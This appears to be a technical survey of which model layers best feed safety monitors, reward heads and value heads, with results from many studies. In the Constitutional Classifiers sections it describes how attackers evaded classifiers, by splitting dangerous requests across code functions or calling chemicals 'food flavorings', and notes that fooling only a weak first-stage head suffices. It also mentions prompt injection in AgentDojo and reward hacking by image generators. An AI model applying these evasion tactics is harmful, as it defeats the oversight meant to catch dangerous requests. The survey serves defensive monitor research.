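Jiao and Anderson's procedure is a good model. Before training anything, they set aside 20% of the trajectories as a test set. They kept trajectories with the same scenario and user request on the same side of the split, because otherwise a head could do well on the test set by recognising near-copies of its training examples. They then divided the remaining 80% into four parts, trained on three and scored on the fourth, and repeated this until each part had been scored. They used these scores to choose the layer, the pooling rule and the strength of regularisation (a penalty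 on large weights). Finally, they refitted the chosen head on all the training data and scored it once on the test set. It got 80.7, close to its validation score of 80.9, so choosing the settings by validation score had inflated that score very little.

A layer from a plateau is also a safer choice than an isolated peak. Each layer only adds an update to the hidden states it receives, so usefulness should usually change gradually from one layer to the next. If layers 15 to 19 all score between 83.0 and 83.4, while layer 27 scores 83.9 and its neighbours score about 82, the peak at layer 27 is probably luck, and layer 17 is the better choice. A simple way to favour plateaus is to average each layer's score with those of its two neighbours before comparing layers.

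A random split puts examples from the same datasets in both the training and test sets, so a layer can score best by making those datasets easy to tell apart. The layer search therefore also needs to test the head on whole datasets and types of attack that were left out of its training.

### Reading several layers at once

A head can also avoid the choice by reading many layers. The simplest design is stacking. Train a linear head at every layer, let m_ℓ be the score (before the sigmoid) from layer ℓ, and train a second small classifier on those scores:

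s = σ(Σ a_ℓ m_ℓ + b)

The second classifier used in stacking needs only one weight per layer and a constant. Sim and Park found that stacking raised the average AUROC from 0.941 for the best single layer to 0.954. Their method, Geometry-Lite, which also uses features such as how many layers' scores fall on the unsafe side of the boundary and by how much, reached 0.955. Adding features for how the scores change from one layer to the next made almost no difference.

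Stacking helped more at the strict thresholds required for deployed monitors. With 3% of harmless prompts flagged, the best single layer caught 56.4% of harmful prompts and stacking caught 64.1%.

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, combine the hidden states themselves in two stages. In the version that is easiest to follow, the steps are:

1. At each layer, the head pools the tokens with learned weights, much as an ordinary attention head does. But each token's weight is proportional to e raised to tanh(w · h_t), where the function tanh keeps the score between −1 and 1. This gives one summary vector per layer.
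2. The head pools the layer summaries in the same way, which leaves a single vector.
3. A linear classifier turns that vector into a label.

The scores in this design lie between −1 and 1, so no item can get more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. Llama-3.2-3B has 29 summaries, one for each of its 28 layers and one for the vectors that enter the first layer. Each layer can get at most 7.4 / (7.4 + 28), or 21%, of the weight, so the head always blends layers. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a single informative token can get at most 0.7% of the weight, so this version still dilutes its signal, though less than a plain mean does.

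Meyoyan and Del Corro's stronger version replaces the scoring step with a small self-attention block, which mixes information across the items before the head pools them. It has about 35 million trainable parameters, compared with 100,000 for the simpler version. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts labelled for toxicity, the heads on Llama-3.2-3B got the following F1 scores.

| Method | F1 on ToxicChat |
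|---|---|
| Plain pooling over tokens and layers | 73.53 |
| A classifier on the model's output scores for the first reply token | 77.8 |
| Learned weights for tokens and layers | 80.49 |
| Self-attention over tokens and layers | 84.51 |

Reading every layer was not enough by itself, since plain pooling did worse than reusing the output scores (Meyoyan and Del Corro took the output-score figure from earlier work). The best head reads more layers and more tokens than the output-score classifier, and it has far more parameters. None of the four methods puts the same self-attention head on a single intermediate layer, so the 6.7-point improvement can't all be credited to depth. On WildGuardMix, where the output-score classifier used the same Llama model, the improvement was 4.8 points.

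Jiao and Anderson's multi-layer readout keeps individual coordinates from each layer. They first pool each layer's hidden states into one vector and put its coordinates on a common scale. At each layer they then train a temporary linear probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They rank the coordinates by the size of their weights, ignoring signs, and keep the smallest set that accounts for a chosen share of the total, such as 90%. If a layer had four coordinates with weights of 6, −3, 0.5 and 0.5, they would keep the first two, which account for 9 of the total of 10. Finally, they join the surviving coordinates from all layers into one vector, train a classifier on it, and average several such classifiers with different settings.

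On Qwen3-4B, the multi-layer readout raised macro-F1 from 80.7 for the single-layer probe to 86.2, but an ensemble that averaged several single-layer probes reached 85.4. The results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar, with 81.6 for one probe, 85.1 for the ensemble and 85.4 for the multi-layer readout. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging several probes, and the more elaborate selection of coordinates added less than a point.

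The gains also varied widely between benchmarks. On R-Judge, where the single Qwen probe already scored 95.0, the multi-layer readout added two points. On AgentDojo, it added almost twelve, from 65.1 to 76.9. In AgentDojo's unsafe cases, an agent carries out instructions that an attacker has planted in its data. These instructions often look like ordinary requests, so a head has to identify where they came from.

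Combining layers thus helps most when the evidence is subtle or the threshold is strict. It helps less when one layer is already close to perfect, and it can't make up for poor heads at the individual layers. Sim and Park also stacked a cruder kind of head, whose weights are the difference between the average hidden states of safe and unsafe prompts. On familiar data, the stack's AUROC was 0.911, below the 0.941 of a well-trained head on a single layer.

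A multi-layer readout can work with only part of the stack. Jiao and Anderson's still scored 85.3 when they restricted it to the layers up to 22. A copy of the model used only for monitoring could drop the 14 layers above that point, which they expect would save about 39% of the computation in each pass. If the same model also has to write a reply, those layers must run anyway, so dropping them from the readout doesn't save that computation.

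### Unfamiliar datasets

All these differences are small compared with the accuracy a head can lose on new data. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained heads on the last token of the last layer to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two sets but fell sharply on harmful prompts from other collections. In the worst case, a head on Gemma-3-27B detected none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

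Several further tests suggest that the heads had learned the style of the prompts. A classifier that counted only words and short phrases did nearly as well on the familiar data. The researchers also used GPT-4o to replace the harmful words while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The heads recognised only 8% to 37% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o changed the phrasing as well, they recognised 83% to 100%.

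Changing the layer didn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues trained heads on the first, middle and last layers with one harmful set (BeaverTailsEval) and one harmless set (Alpaca), then measured the share of harmful prompts the heads caught in an unfamiliar set, AdvBench.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
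| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

The middle layer was slightly better in two models and ten points worse in the third, and every head caught fewer than half of the prompts. When the researchers asked the same models whether a prompt was harmful, the models identified more than 99% of the AdvBench prompts, so the heads hadn't learned to use a distinction that the models could make.

Much of the failure probably comes from the unusually narrow training data, which had only one harmful and one harmless source. Alpaca, the harmless source, consists of instructions, while many of the harmful training prompts were questions. A head that learned to tell questions from instructions would classify harmful instructions as safe, which would explain why some results were far worse than guessing.

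Sim and Park's heads had broader training and did better. Sim and Park trained them on six safety benchmarks and tested them on a seventh, holding out each benchmark in turn. The best single layer's average AUROC fell from 0.941 on familiar benchmarks to 0.842 on held-out ones, where stacking averaged 0.889 and Geometry-Lite 0.898. The gap between the single layer and Geometry-Lite was largest on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, where they scored 0.835 and 0.990. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the single layer scored 0.600.

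Changing the layer made little difference in Wang and colleagues' tests, but combining many layers helped here. One possible reason is that the layer that does best on six benchmarks may do poorly on the seventh, and a head that combines layers depends less on choosing the right one.

The type of head also mattered. The crude heads based on averages did worst on familiar data but matched the stacked linear heads on unfamiliar benchmarks, at 0.889. Sim and Park measured how far apart each kind of head placed safe and unsafe prompts, relative to the spread within each group. On the training data, the optimised linear heads separated the prompts about 2.6 times as widely as the heads based on averages. On a new benchmark, they kept only 43% of that separation on average, while the heads based on averages lost none of theirs. The heads based on averages scored higher than the best single layer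 on ToxicChat (0.877 against 0.751) but lower on BeaverTails (0.733 against 0.754).

Combining layers does not prevent safety classifiers for agents from scoring lower on benchmarks left out of training. When Jiao and Anderson left out each benchmark in turn, the average score on Qwen3-4B fell from 80.7 to 62.6 for the single-layer probe and from 86.2 to 65.7 for the multi-layer readout. On TraceSafe, the single-layer probe fell from 77.5 to 41.7, which is below chance.

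Some of the apparent failures are disagreements about what counts as harmful. Oldfield and colleagues trained a linear head on WildGuardMix and tested it on ToxicChat. It caught 79% of the toxic prompts, but about two-thirds of the prompts it flagged were harmless according to ToxicChat's labels. Their nonlinear heads flagged requests such as "Show me some bikini wallpapers", which is not labeled toxic in ToxicChat. Changing the layer can't fix this, because a head learns its definition of harm from its training labels. An operator has to label examples according to the policy the monitor will enforce.

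Layer selection can include a test on unfamiliar data. For their tests on held-out benchmarks, Jiao and Anderson selected each readout by leaving out one of the five training benchmarks at a time and scoring each layer's head on the one left out. Inputs that an attacker has optimised against the head need a separate test.

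## Which layers serve reward and value heads best

A reward head usually reads the last layer's hidden state at the last token. Developers replace the matrix that produces next-token scores with a single row of weights, so that the model outputs one number. They then usually fine-tune the whole model on human comparisons. Whether the last layer is a good place for the head depends mostly on that fine-tuning. On a frozen backbone, intermediate layers or combinations of layers tend to do better. If the backbone trains along with the head, training can bring the relevant information to whichever layer the head reads, and reading from a later layer lets more layers contribute to the score.

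### Frozen language models

A language model's hidden states contain information about whether its own answer is correct. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B solve 3,000 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the tokens of a solution, compressed the average to 50 numbers and fitted a linear classifier to separate correct from incorrect solutions. On held-out data, the classifiers were about 80% accurate at every layer.

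This flat profile may partly reflect differences in problem difficulty. Suppose half the problems are easy, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. A head that detects only whether a problem is easy could predict whether a solution is correct with 90% accuracy. But it would give every solution to the same problem the same score, so it couldn't be used to choose between them. Detecting an easy problem may take little more than its vocabulary, which even the earliest layers encode.

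A better test is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N solutions to one problem and a reward head picks one. Guo and colleagues built a head for this purpose called SWIFT, which works as follows:

1. For each token, SWIFT joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, that means 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers each (32 layers plus the vectors that enter the first layer), or 135,168 numbers per token.
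2. One linear function of this vector gives the token's reward r_t. Another, followed by a sigmoid, gives a gate g_t between 0 and 1.
3. The score of the whole solution is the average of the token rewards, weighted by the gates:

R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

4. The system returns the solution with the highest R.

If three tokens have rewards of 2, −1 and 1 and gates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the score is 1.47, compared with a plain average of 0.67. The gates allow informative tokens to be given more weight. In the paper's examples, the most extreme values often fell on numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "answer".

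SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters on Llama-3.1-8B, while the reward models in the comparison have 7 to 13 billion. Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT with the cross-entropy loss to predict whether a solution was correct, using 6,000 problems per dataset and eight solutions per problem. The table shows the percentage of 500 MATH problems that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly when each method picked the solution. With only one solution per problem, it answered 47.2% correctly.

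| Method | 4 solutions | 16 solutions | 64 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT on all layers | 55.4 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| SWIFT on layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 | 55.8 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| SWIFT on next-token scores | 54.2 | 54.4 | 55.8 |
| Skywork-Reward, a fine-tuned reward model | 52.2 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| Eurus, a reward model fine-tuned further on the same data | 51.8 | 53.0 | 50.2 |

SWIFT had an advantage over Skywork-Reward because it was trained on the same kinds of problem and on solutions by the same model. The further-trained Eurus is a fairer comparison because it had that advantage too. Across three language models and the three values of N, SWIFT beat this version of Eurus by an average of 6.4 points on MATH, 8.0 on a code comprehension test and 0.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Each score in the table has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the smaller gaps could be due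 to chance.

The four-layer version averaged 74.5% over three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 74.6% for the version using all layers, so most of the 33 vectors added little. But both versions include the last layer, and Guo and colleagues did not run best-of-N selection with one layer at a time.

The version that uses next-token scores is close to the missing last-layer test. The scores are a linear function of the normalised last hidden state, and they should preserve nearly all of its information because there are many more scores than dimensions in that state. A linear head on the scores can therefore compute roughly what a linear head on the normalised last layer could. Averaged over the three language models on MATH, this version scored 52.8%, compared with 57.5% for all layers. Earlier layers seem to add several points, although the inputs also differ in scale, which can affect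 training. The comparison can't separate the benefit of using a middle layer from that of combining layers.

In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) also combined all layers, but to score safety. They trained a linear classifier on the last token's hidden state at each layer and merged the classifiers' outputs with learned weights. Using the merged score to pick among several answers lowered the average share of unsafe answers from 41.1% to 25.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 26.1% to 14.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-2-13B, the share fell only from 38.4% to 36.3%, so a larger backbone does not guarantee a better reward head.

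Some evidence also favours late layers. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states of responses that people preferred or rejected. Two responses with the same label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels, and this gap widened with depth. They therefore feed last-layer hidden states from the model they are training into the head of a separate reward model. But their similarity measure covers every direction of the hidden state, and a linear head needs only one, so a middle layer with a small similarity gap could still support an accurate head.

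### Value heads and sparse signals

A value head has to predict success before the answer is complete. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained two-layer heads on single layers of several language models to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They used temporal difference learning, which compares each prediction with the next one rather than only with the final result. If the head predicts a 50% chance at one token and 80% at the next, the difference of 0.3 is an error that training tries to reduce. At the end, training compares the last prediction with the reward, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. They chose this method partly because a head trained directly on the final reward could rely on fixed features of the question.

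Xu and colleagues then tested how much of the hidden state the head needed. They ranked the input coordinates by the total size of their weights in the head's first layer, removed the lowest-ranked ones and measured the AUROC again. In layers 2 to 4 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the AUROC barely fell when the head kept less than 1% of the 5,120 coordinates, or about 50. They call these coordinates value neurons and report finding them at various layers in Qwen, Llama and Phi models.

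The result suggests that a value head can be very small, but it is weaker evidence that a head on early layers can score an answer. Xu and colleagues took these measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The head could only estimate how hard the question was for this model, and its AUROC was moderate. At the end of the response, where the head could also use the answer, the AUROC mostly stayed above 0.8.

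To test whether the model uses these coordinates, the researchers set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and gave it 500 MATH problems. The unmodified model solved 75.2%. With the value neurons zeroed, it solved 37.0% for layer 2, 13.6% for layer 3, 29.4% for layer 4 and 1.2% for layer 5. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never lowered the score by more than 1.8 points.

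To check whether the head had simply selected coordinates essential to the whole computation, Xu and colleagues tested the model on questions that require recalling a fact. After they removed the value neurons in layer 2, accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one such benchmark and fell by 3.0 on another, while it fell by 40.2 points on GSM8K. A total breakdown is therefore unlikely. A moderate general disruption could still hurt mathematics more, because mathematical solutions are much longer than factual answers, which gives errors more room to accumulate.

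The researchers call the evidence preliminary. They note that the selected coordinates may overlap with those that have unusually large values, and that heads trained on different samples might select different coordinates. However, the selected coordinates overlapped more than expected by chance between heads trained on different datasets, and between two models fine-tuned from the same base model.

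### Fine-tuned reward models

When the whole model trains for reward, the score can form very late in the stack. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, measured this in two finished reward models with 32 layers each, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Both started from Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. The method takes the weight vector w of the model's own last-layer head and applies it to the last token's hidden state at every earlier layer. For a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, the difference at layer ℓ is

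Δ_ℓ = w · h_ℓ(preferred) − w · h_ℓ(rejected)

For each of 695 pairs of answers from a standard benchmark, Nadaf recorded the depth at which this difference first reached half its final size. The table shows the average depth as a fraction of the stack, with the standard deviation across pairs.

| What the pair tests | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
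| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

In Skywork-Reward, half of the preference typically appears only around layer 29. ArmoRM reaches the halfway point earlier and much less consistently. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's design, which scores 19 separate qualities and weights them according to the prompt. The measurement is also cruder for ArmoRM, because Nadaf replaced the 19 directions with their average. The final differences along that average were only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 4.5 to 9.4 in Skywork-Reward. The two models use different scales, but if some of ArmoRM's final differences are close to zero, small fluctuations in an early layer could cross the halfway mark by chance.

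Neither column shows which layer is best for a new head. Suppose that at layer 20 the preferred answer has the hidden state (0, 3) and the rejected one has (0, 1), and that the final head has weights w = (1, 0). The final head would give both answers the same score at this layer, but a new head with weights (0, 1) would separate them. Later layers may only move this information into the direction that the final head uses. Finding out how much an earlier layer encodes would require training a new head there.

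Early layers may do much of the computation behind the score, even though it appears late. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so the final reward is a sum of contributions from every attention and MLP part. The last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs that Nadaf examined. Nadaf then replaced the output of one part at a time with its output for the rejected answer and measured the change in reward. For one helpfulness pair in Skywork-Reward, the largest changes came from the first two layers, but replacing the late MLPs had almost no effect. This test doesn't show where the model makes its judgement either, because later layers depend on everything the first layers produce. It also covered only one pair for each quality tested.

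Fine-tuning through a last-layer head is probably one reason the score forms in the late layers. The loss depends on w · h only at the last layer, so training does not directly teach intermediate layers to express the preference along w. Reward training also no longer requires the last layers to produce good next-token scores, so their weights can change to turn features from earlier layers into a reward. This is an interpretation, because Nadaf analysed only finished reward models, not the same models before reward training. It fits Jiao and Anderson's finding that the best layer for detecting harm moved towards the end of the stack after fine-tuning.

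Skywork-Reward's score, which forms in the late layers, was less useful for picking solutions to MATH problems than SWIFT's linear head on a frozen model. But Skywork-Reward was trained on general preferences and SWIFT on correctness on MATH itself, so this result doesn't show that last-layer heads are worse in general.

### Image generators

Image generators allow a more direct comparison, because researchers have tested both frozen and fine-tuned versions of the same backbone. *DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a text-to-image model with 38 layers and 8.1 billion parameters, into a reward model. The generator takes compressed, noisy images as input, so DiT-Reward compresses the finished image and adds a very small amount of noise. It passes the result through the generator with the prompt, averages the hidden states of the image patches at each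 chosen layer, joins the averages and feeds them to a small multilayer head. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of images that people have compared.

The first heads were each trained on a single layer of the frozen generator. Their accuracy on HPDv3, a benchmark of human preferences between images where guessing would score 50%, rose from 58.71% at layer 0 to 71.98% at layer 24, about two-thirds of the way up, then declined in the final layers. The decline fits the explanation that a generator's last layers specialise in estimating what to remove from the noisy image.

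Combining layers helped only slightly. Yang and colleagues grouped the layers into four blocks by the similarity of their hidden states, which was about 0.94 within a block and 0.71 to 0.75 between blocks. The best combination they highlight uses one layer from each of the first two blocks and reached 72.65%, 0.67 points above layer 24 alone. Two layers from the same block did worse, probably because they encode much of the same information.

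Fine-tuning the generator made a much larger difference. The default reward model reads layers 15, 23, 28 and 37. The table gives its accuracy on four preference benchmarks with and without fine-tuning. The table also includes a smaller version of the generator and HPSv3, a reward model built on a vision-language model and trained on the same data mixture.

| Backbone | ImageReward | PickScore | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
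|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large generator, frozen | 57.5 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 72.3 |
| Large generator, fine-tuned | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 |
| Medium generator, fine-tuned | 57.9 | 60.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

Fine-tuning added 5.3 to 9.5 points, far more than choosing between good layers or combining them. Without fine-tuning, the large generator did only about as well as the fine-tuned medium one. Yang and colleagues ran their layer sweep on the frozen generator, so layer 24 may not be best after fine-tuning, when the last layers no longer estimate noise.

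In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare reward models that keep different numbers of layers from a generator that does change during training. Their model, DiNa-LRM, keeps the first 12 of the 24 layers in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and reads layers 4, 8 and 12. They train the backbone with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them. They also built versions that keep 8, 16 or 20 layers.

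| Layers kept | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74.39 | 72.28 | 68.07 |
| 12 | 82.13 | 75.04 | 71.49 |
| 16 | 82.57 | 75.16 | 71.85 |
| 20 | 83.44 | 75.37 | 72.76 |

Accuracy rose with depth through layer 20, and most of the gain came by layer 12, especially on HPDv3, the source of the training data. This does not necessarily contradict the frozen sweep in *DiT-Reward*, because keeping more layers here gives training more layers to adapt as well as giving the head a deeper readout. None of the four versions keeps the whole stack, so accuracy could still decline in the last four layers.

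At the default depth of 12 layers, freezing the backbone lowered the average from 71.49% to 70.27%, a much smaller loss than Yang and colleagues found. This may be because LoRA changes the backbone less than full fine-tuning does, or because Liu and colleagues use a stronger head. Their head uses learned queries that attend to both image and text tokens, while the one in *DiT-Reward* averages over image patches. The frozen 12-layer model scored 73.52% on HPDv3, slightly above the 72.3% of the much larger frozen model in *DiT-Reward*. The two groups' test procedures differ a little (HPSv3 scores 76.0% in one and 76.9% in the other), but the larger generator had no advantage here.

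Image generators also require a choice with no counterpart in ordinary language models, namely how much noise to add before reading the layers. If t is the noise level, the input is (1 − t) times the clean image plus t times random noise. Liu and colleagues train on all levels and assume that comparisons become less certain as noise hides more of the image. In their model, the probability that people prefer image A to image B is

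Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(2(2t² + 0.01)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the head's score. A score difference of 0.5 implies near certainty at t = 0 but only a 64% probability at t = 0.7. Large errors on very noisy images therefore have less influence on training.

Training at a single noise level gave averages between 64.9% and 68.8%. Spreading training over all levels raised the average to 70.7%, and adjusting the uncertainty raised it to 71.5%. Reading the same image at three noise levels and combining the results gave 72.5%, about the same as keeping 20 layers instead of 12. The Liu design was most accurate at intermediate noise levels, between about 0.3 and 0.7. Yang and colleagues used only 0.005, so a layer sweep at a higher noise level might have given different results.

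High accuracy on human comparisons didn't prevent reward hacking. Yang and colleagues trained the large generator to maximise the score from *DiT-Reward*, and in a separate run the score from HPSv3. GPT-5's average rating of the images, out of 10, was 7.29 before this training, 7.41 over the course of training with *DiT-Reward* and 7.18 with HPSv3. Gemini 3 Flash's averages were 6.53, 7.02 and 6.61. But the *DiT-Reward* score kept rising after the outside ratings had peaked. Faces and objects became rigid and front-facing, false details accumulated, and the images followed their prompts less closely.

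Liu and colleagues saw similar problems after long training on DiNa-LRM's score. Their generator added people the prompt hadn't mentioned and drifted towards an anime style. Each group used one fixed set of layers for these runs, so the results don't show whether reading from different layers would have delayed the reward hacking.

### Robot policies

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. These models need value heads because a task can take thousands of steps and success becomes clear only at the end. Published value heads usually read middle or late layers, but little direct evidence supports that choice.

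*IG-RFT* (Su, Kong et al., 2026) attaches a critic to π0.5, a widely used robot model. The critic reads the keys and values that attention computes at layers 11, 14 and 17 of the 18-layer backbone, rather than the hidden states. Eight learned queries gather information from them, and three small heads turn the result into predictions. Two heads predict the reward still to come, for the whole task and for the current subtask. The third predicts whether the robot is handling an object, which the system uses to reduce random variation in delicate movements. *IG-RFT* detaches the gradients, so training the critic does not change the robot model.

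The critic's predictions determine how much the robot learns from each recorded action. The advantage of an action is the reward collected over the next few steps, plus the predicted value afterwards, minus the predicted value before. If the critic predicts 0.60 before an action and 0.50 after it, and the robot collects a reward of 0.20 in between, the advantage is 0.10. Training weights each action by e^(A/0.05), where A is the advantage, so this one gets about 7.4 times the weight of an action with zero advantage.

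On four long tasks, such as packing a parcel, the full system succeeded in 85.0% of trials. The same robot model trained only to imitate demonstrations succeeded in 18.8%, and the better of two standard reinforcement learning methods reached 40.0%. Much of this improvement came from corrections that human operators made during training, which the other methods did not receive. Before this correction stage, the system with its critic also reached 40.0%.

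Su and colleagues chose their three layers without comparing them with others. They argue that deeper layers contain the richest semantic information and that using every layer would be slow and redundant. Their ablations remove parts of the reward and the adjustment of random variation, but keep the same three layers. The results show that a critic using these layers can be part of a successful system, but not that these layers are better than layers 5, 8 and 11, or than the last layer alone.

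In *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming over Action Chunks for Steering VLA Policies* (Park, 2026), the critic has its own 2-billion-parameter vision-language backbone. Park froze layers 1 to 14, fine-tuned layers 15 to 18 and discarded the layers above. Park took the idea of tuning four upper layers from GR00T N1.6, another robot model, and did not compare readout layers.

At each decision, the robot model proposes 16 sequences of ten actions, and this critic scores them and selects one. On 18 simulated kitchen tasks, this raised the success rate of π0.5 from 49.7% to 59.2% without changing π0.5. A critic with the same architecture but a more conventional training method reached 50.8%, so the readout layers alone can't explain the gain.

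How the system used the scores mattered about as much. When it always executed the highest-scoring sequence, success was only 51.9%, because an unusually high score is often an error on an unfamiliar sequence. Park's rule first discards any sequence whose score exceeds the upper quartile of the 16 scores by more than half the distance between the quartiles. If the quartiles are 4 and 6, the limit is 7, and the system discards a sequence with a score of 9.

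Park also tested the conventional training method with a simpler critic, which averages features from the frozen backbone and passes them to a small network. With the same number of training steps and the same batch size, π0.5 succeeded in 42.5% of trials, less often than with no critic. Fine-tuning layers 15 to 18 and giving them the robot's state and planned actions as tokens raised this to 50.8%. The two critics differ in backbone training, pooling and the handling of actions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

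## Cost, speed and use in deployed systems

A monitoring head on the model that serves users adds very little computation, because the model already computes its hidden states to write a reply. A separate guard model, the usual alternative, has to process the same text again. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that putting a linear head on every layer of a model with 46 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token in total. They estimate that a guard model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

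This saving is available at any depth because the model already runs every layer to produce the next token. A head on any single layer would need only about 8,000 additional operations.

Stopping at an intermediate layer saves computation only if the later layers are not needed for anything else. Jiao and Anderson expect to save about 39% of the computation this way in a copy of the model used only for monitoring. A model that also answers users can skip its later layers only for prompts that the system blocks. If a head halfway through the layers blocks 0.05% of prompts, skipping the remaining layers for those prompts saves about 0.025% of the computation spent on reading prompts.

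### Anthropic's study of cheap monitors

Cunningham and colleagues' earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared several ways to reuse a model's computation. They trained classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons and half harmless. Many used jailbreak templates, ciphers or different languages. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised dangerous questions, some with types of disguise absent from training, and 2,500 prompts that human attackers had used to get harmful answers from other Claude models.

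The study tested three linear heads on intermediate layers but did not specify which layers. One used mean pooling, and another took the highest moving average of the token scores. The third, a suffix head, read the hidden state at the end of a question appended to the prompt. The question was whether the prompt contained harmful biological information.

The researchers also tried replacing the intermediate readout with a copy of the model's final layer, which they trained to complete the same added question with "harmful" or "not". The copy and the original share all the earlier layers, and the original still writes the reply, so training the copy doesn't change what users see.

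| Classifier | Extra computation (% of main model) | Accuracy on the test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head, mean pooling | 0.1 | Below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Linear head, moving average | 0.1 | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear head, suffix | 3 | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained final layer | 4.25 | About the same as a separate classifier costing 25% |

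The 0.1% and 4.25% figures are only illustrative, because the actual overheads depend on confidential details of the models. The 0.1% figure is probably too high. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion operations per token, and 377,000 operations is 0.0007% of that. Most of the 4.25% seems to come from processing the added question, since the suffix head has an overhead of 3%.

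The retrained layer has its own attention and MLP, so it can compute far more than a linear head. Its success therefore doesn't show that the last layer encodes harm better than an intermediate one. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement. Branching off earlier also takes more computation, because the classifier has to run its own copy of every layer above the branch. In an 80-layer model, running one retrained layer adds 1.25% to the computation and running 16 adds 20%.

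The retrained layer did about as well as much smaller separate classifiers on data like the training data, and better than them on the unfamiliar test prompts. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this advantage to the larger backbone. However, none of the human attackers had targeted these classifiers or known about them.

Reusing hidden states can also save time. A plain linear head adds no delay when it checks a prompt, but the added question delays the suffix head and the retrained layer. When a head checks a reply, it produces a score at about the same time as each token. A separate guard needs at least one more forward pass.

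### Two-stage classification

A cheap head can screen all traffic and send only suspicious cases to a more expensive classifier. The cost for harmless inputs, which make up nearly all traffic, is

cost = c₁ + f · c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of computation that the first and second stages use, and f is the fraction of harmless inputs that the first stage passes to the second. If the head uses 0.1% of the main model's computation and passes on 5% of harmless inputs, and the second stage uses as much computation as the main model, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% of the main model's computation.

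The second stage uses almost all of this compute. Halving f would save 2.5 points, while a head that used no compute would save only 0.1. A retrained final layer, which uses 4.25%, would have to send no more than 0.85% of harmless inputs to the second stage to match the total. In the cheap monitors study, the moving-average head was the best first stage when the total had to stay below 5%. Both this head and the retrained layer cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy on the test prompts.

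In a two-stage system, the second classifier never receives the harmful inputs that the first-stage head misses. If the head sends on 90% of harmful inputs and the second classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Even a perfect second classifier could not raise that above 90%. An attacker therefore needs to fool only the head, which is the weaker classifier. On the fixed test prompts, some two-stage systems slightly outperformed the second classifier alone, probably because the two made different mistakes and the head filtered out some of the second classifier's false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this advantage may not hold against attackers who search for inputs that the head misses.

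### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's first system of this kind, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers got around both by splitting a dangerous request across several functions in a code file, or by telling the model to call chemicals "food flavorings", so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked dangerous by itself. Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the prompt. Attackers then found serious weaknesses about half as often, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

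*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a linear head that reduced the computation needed by joining the hidden states from all layers into one vector. The researchers tested heads on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attacks. With a threshold that flagged 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the all-layer head. Heads on fewer layers did consistently worse. Since even the all-layer head adds almost no computation, restricting it to one layer would save little.

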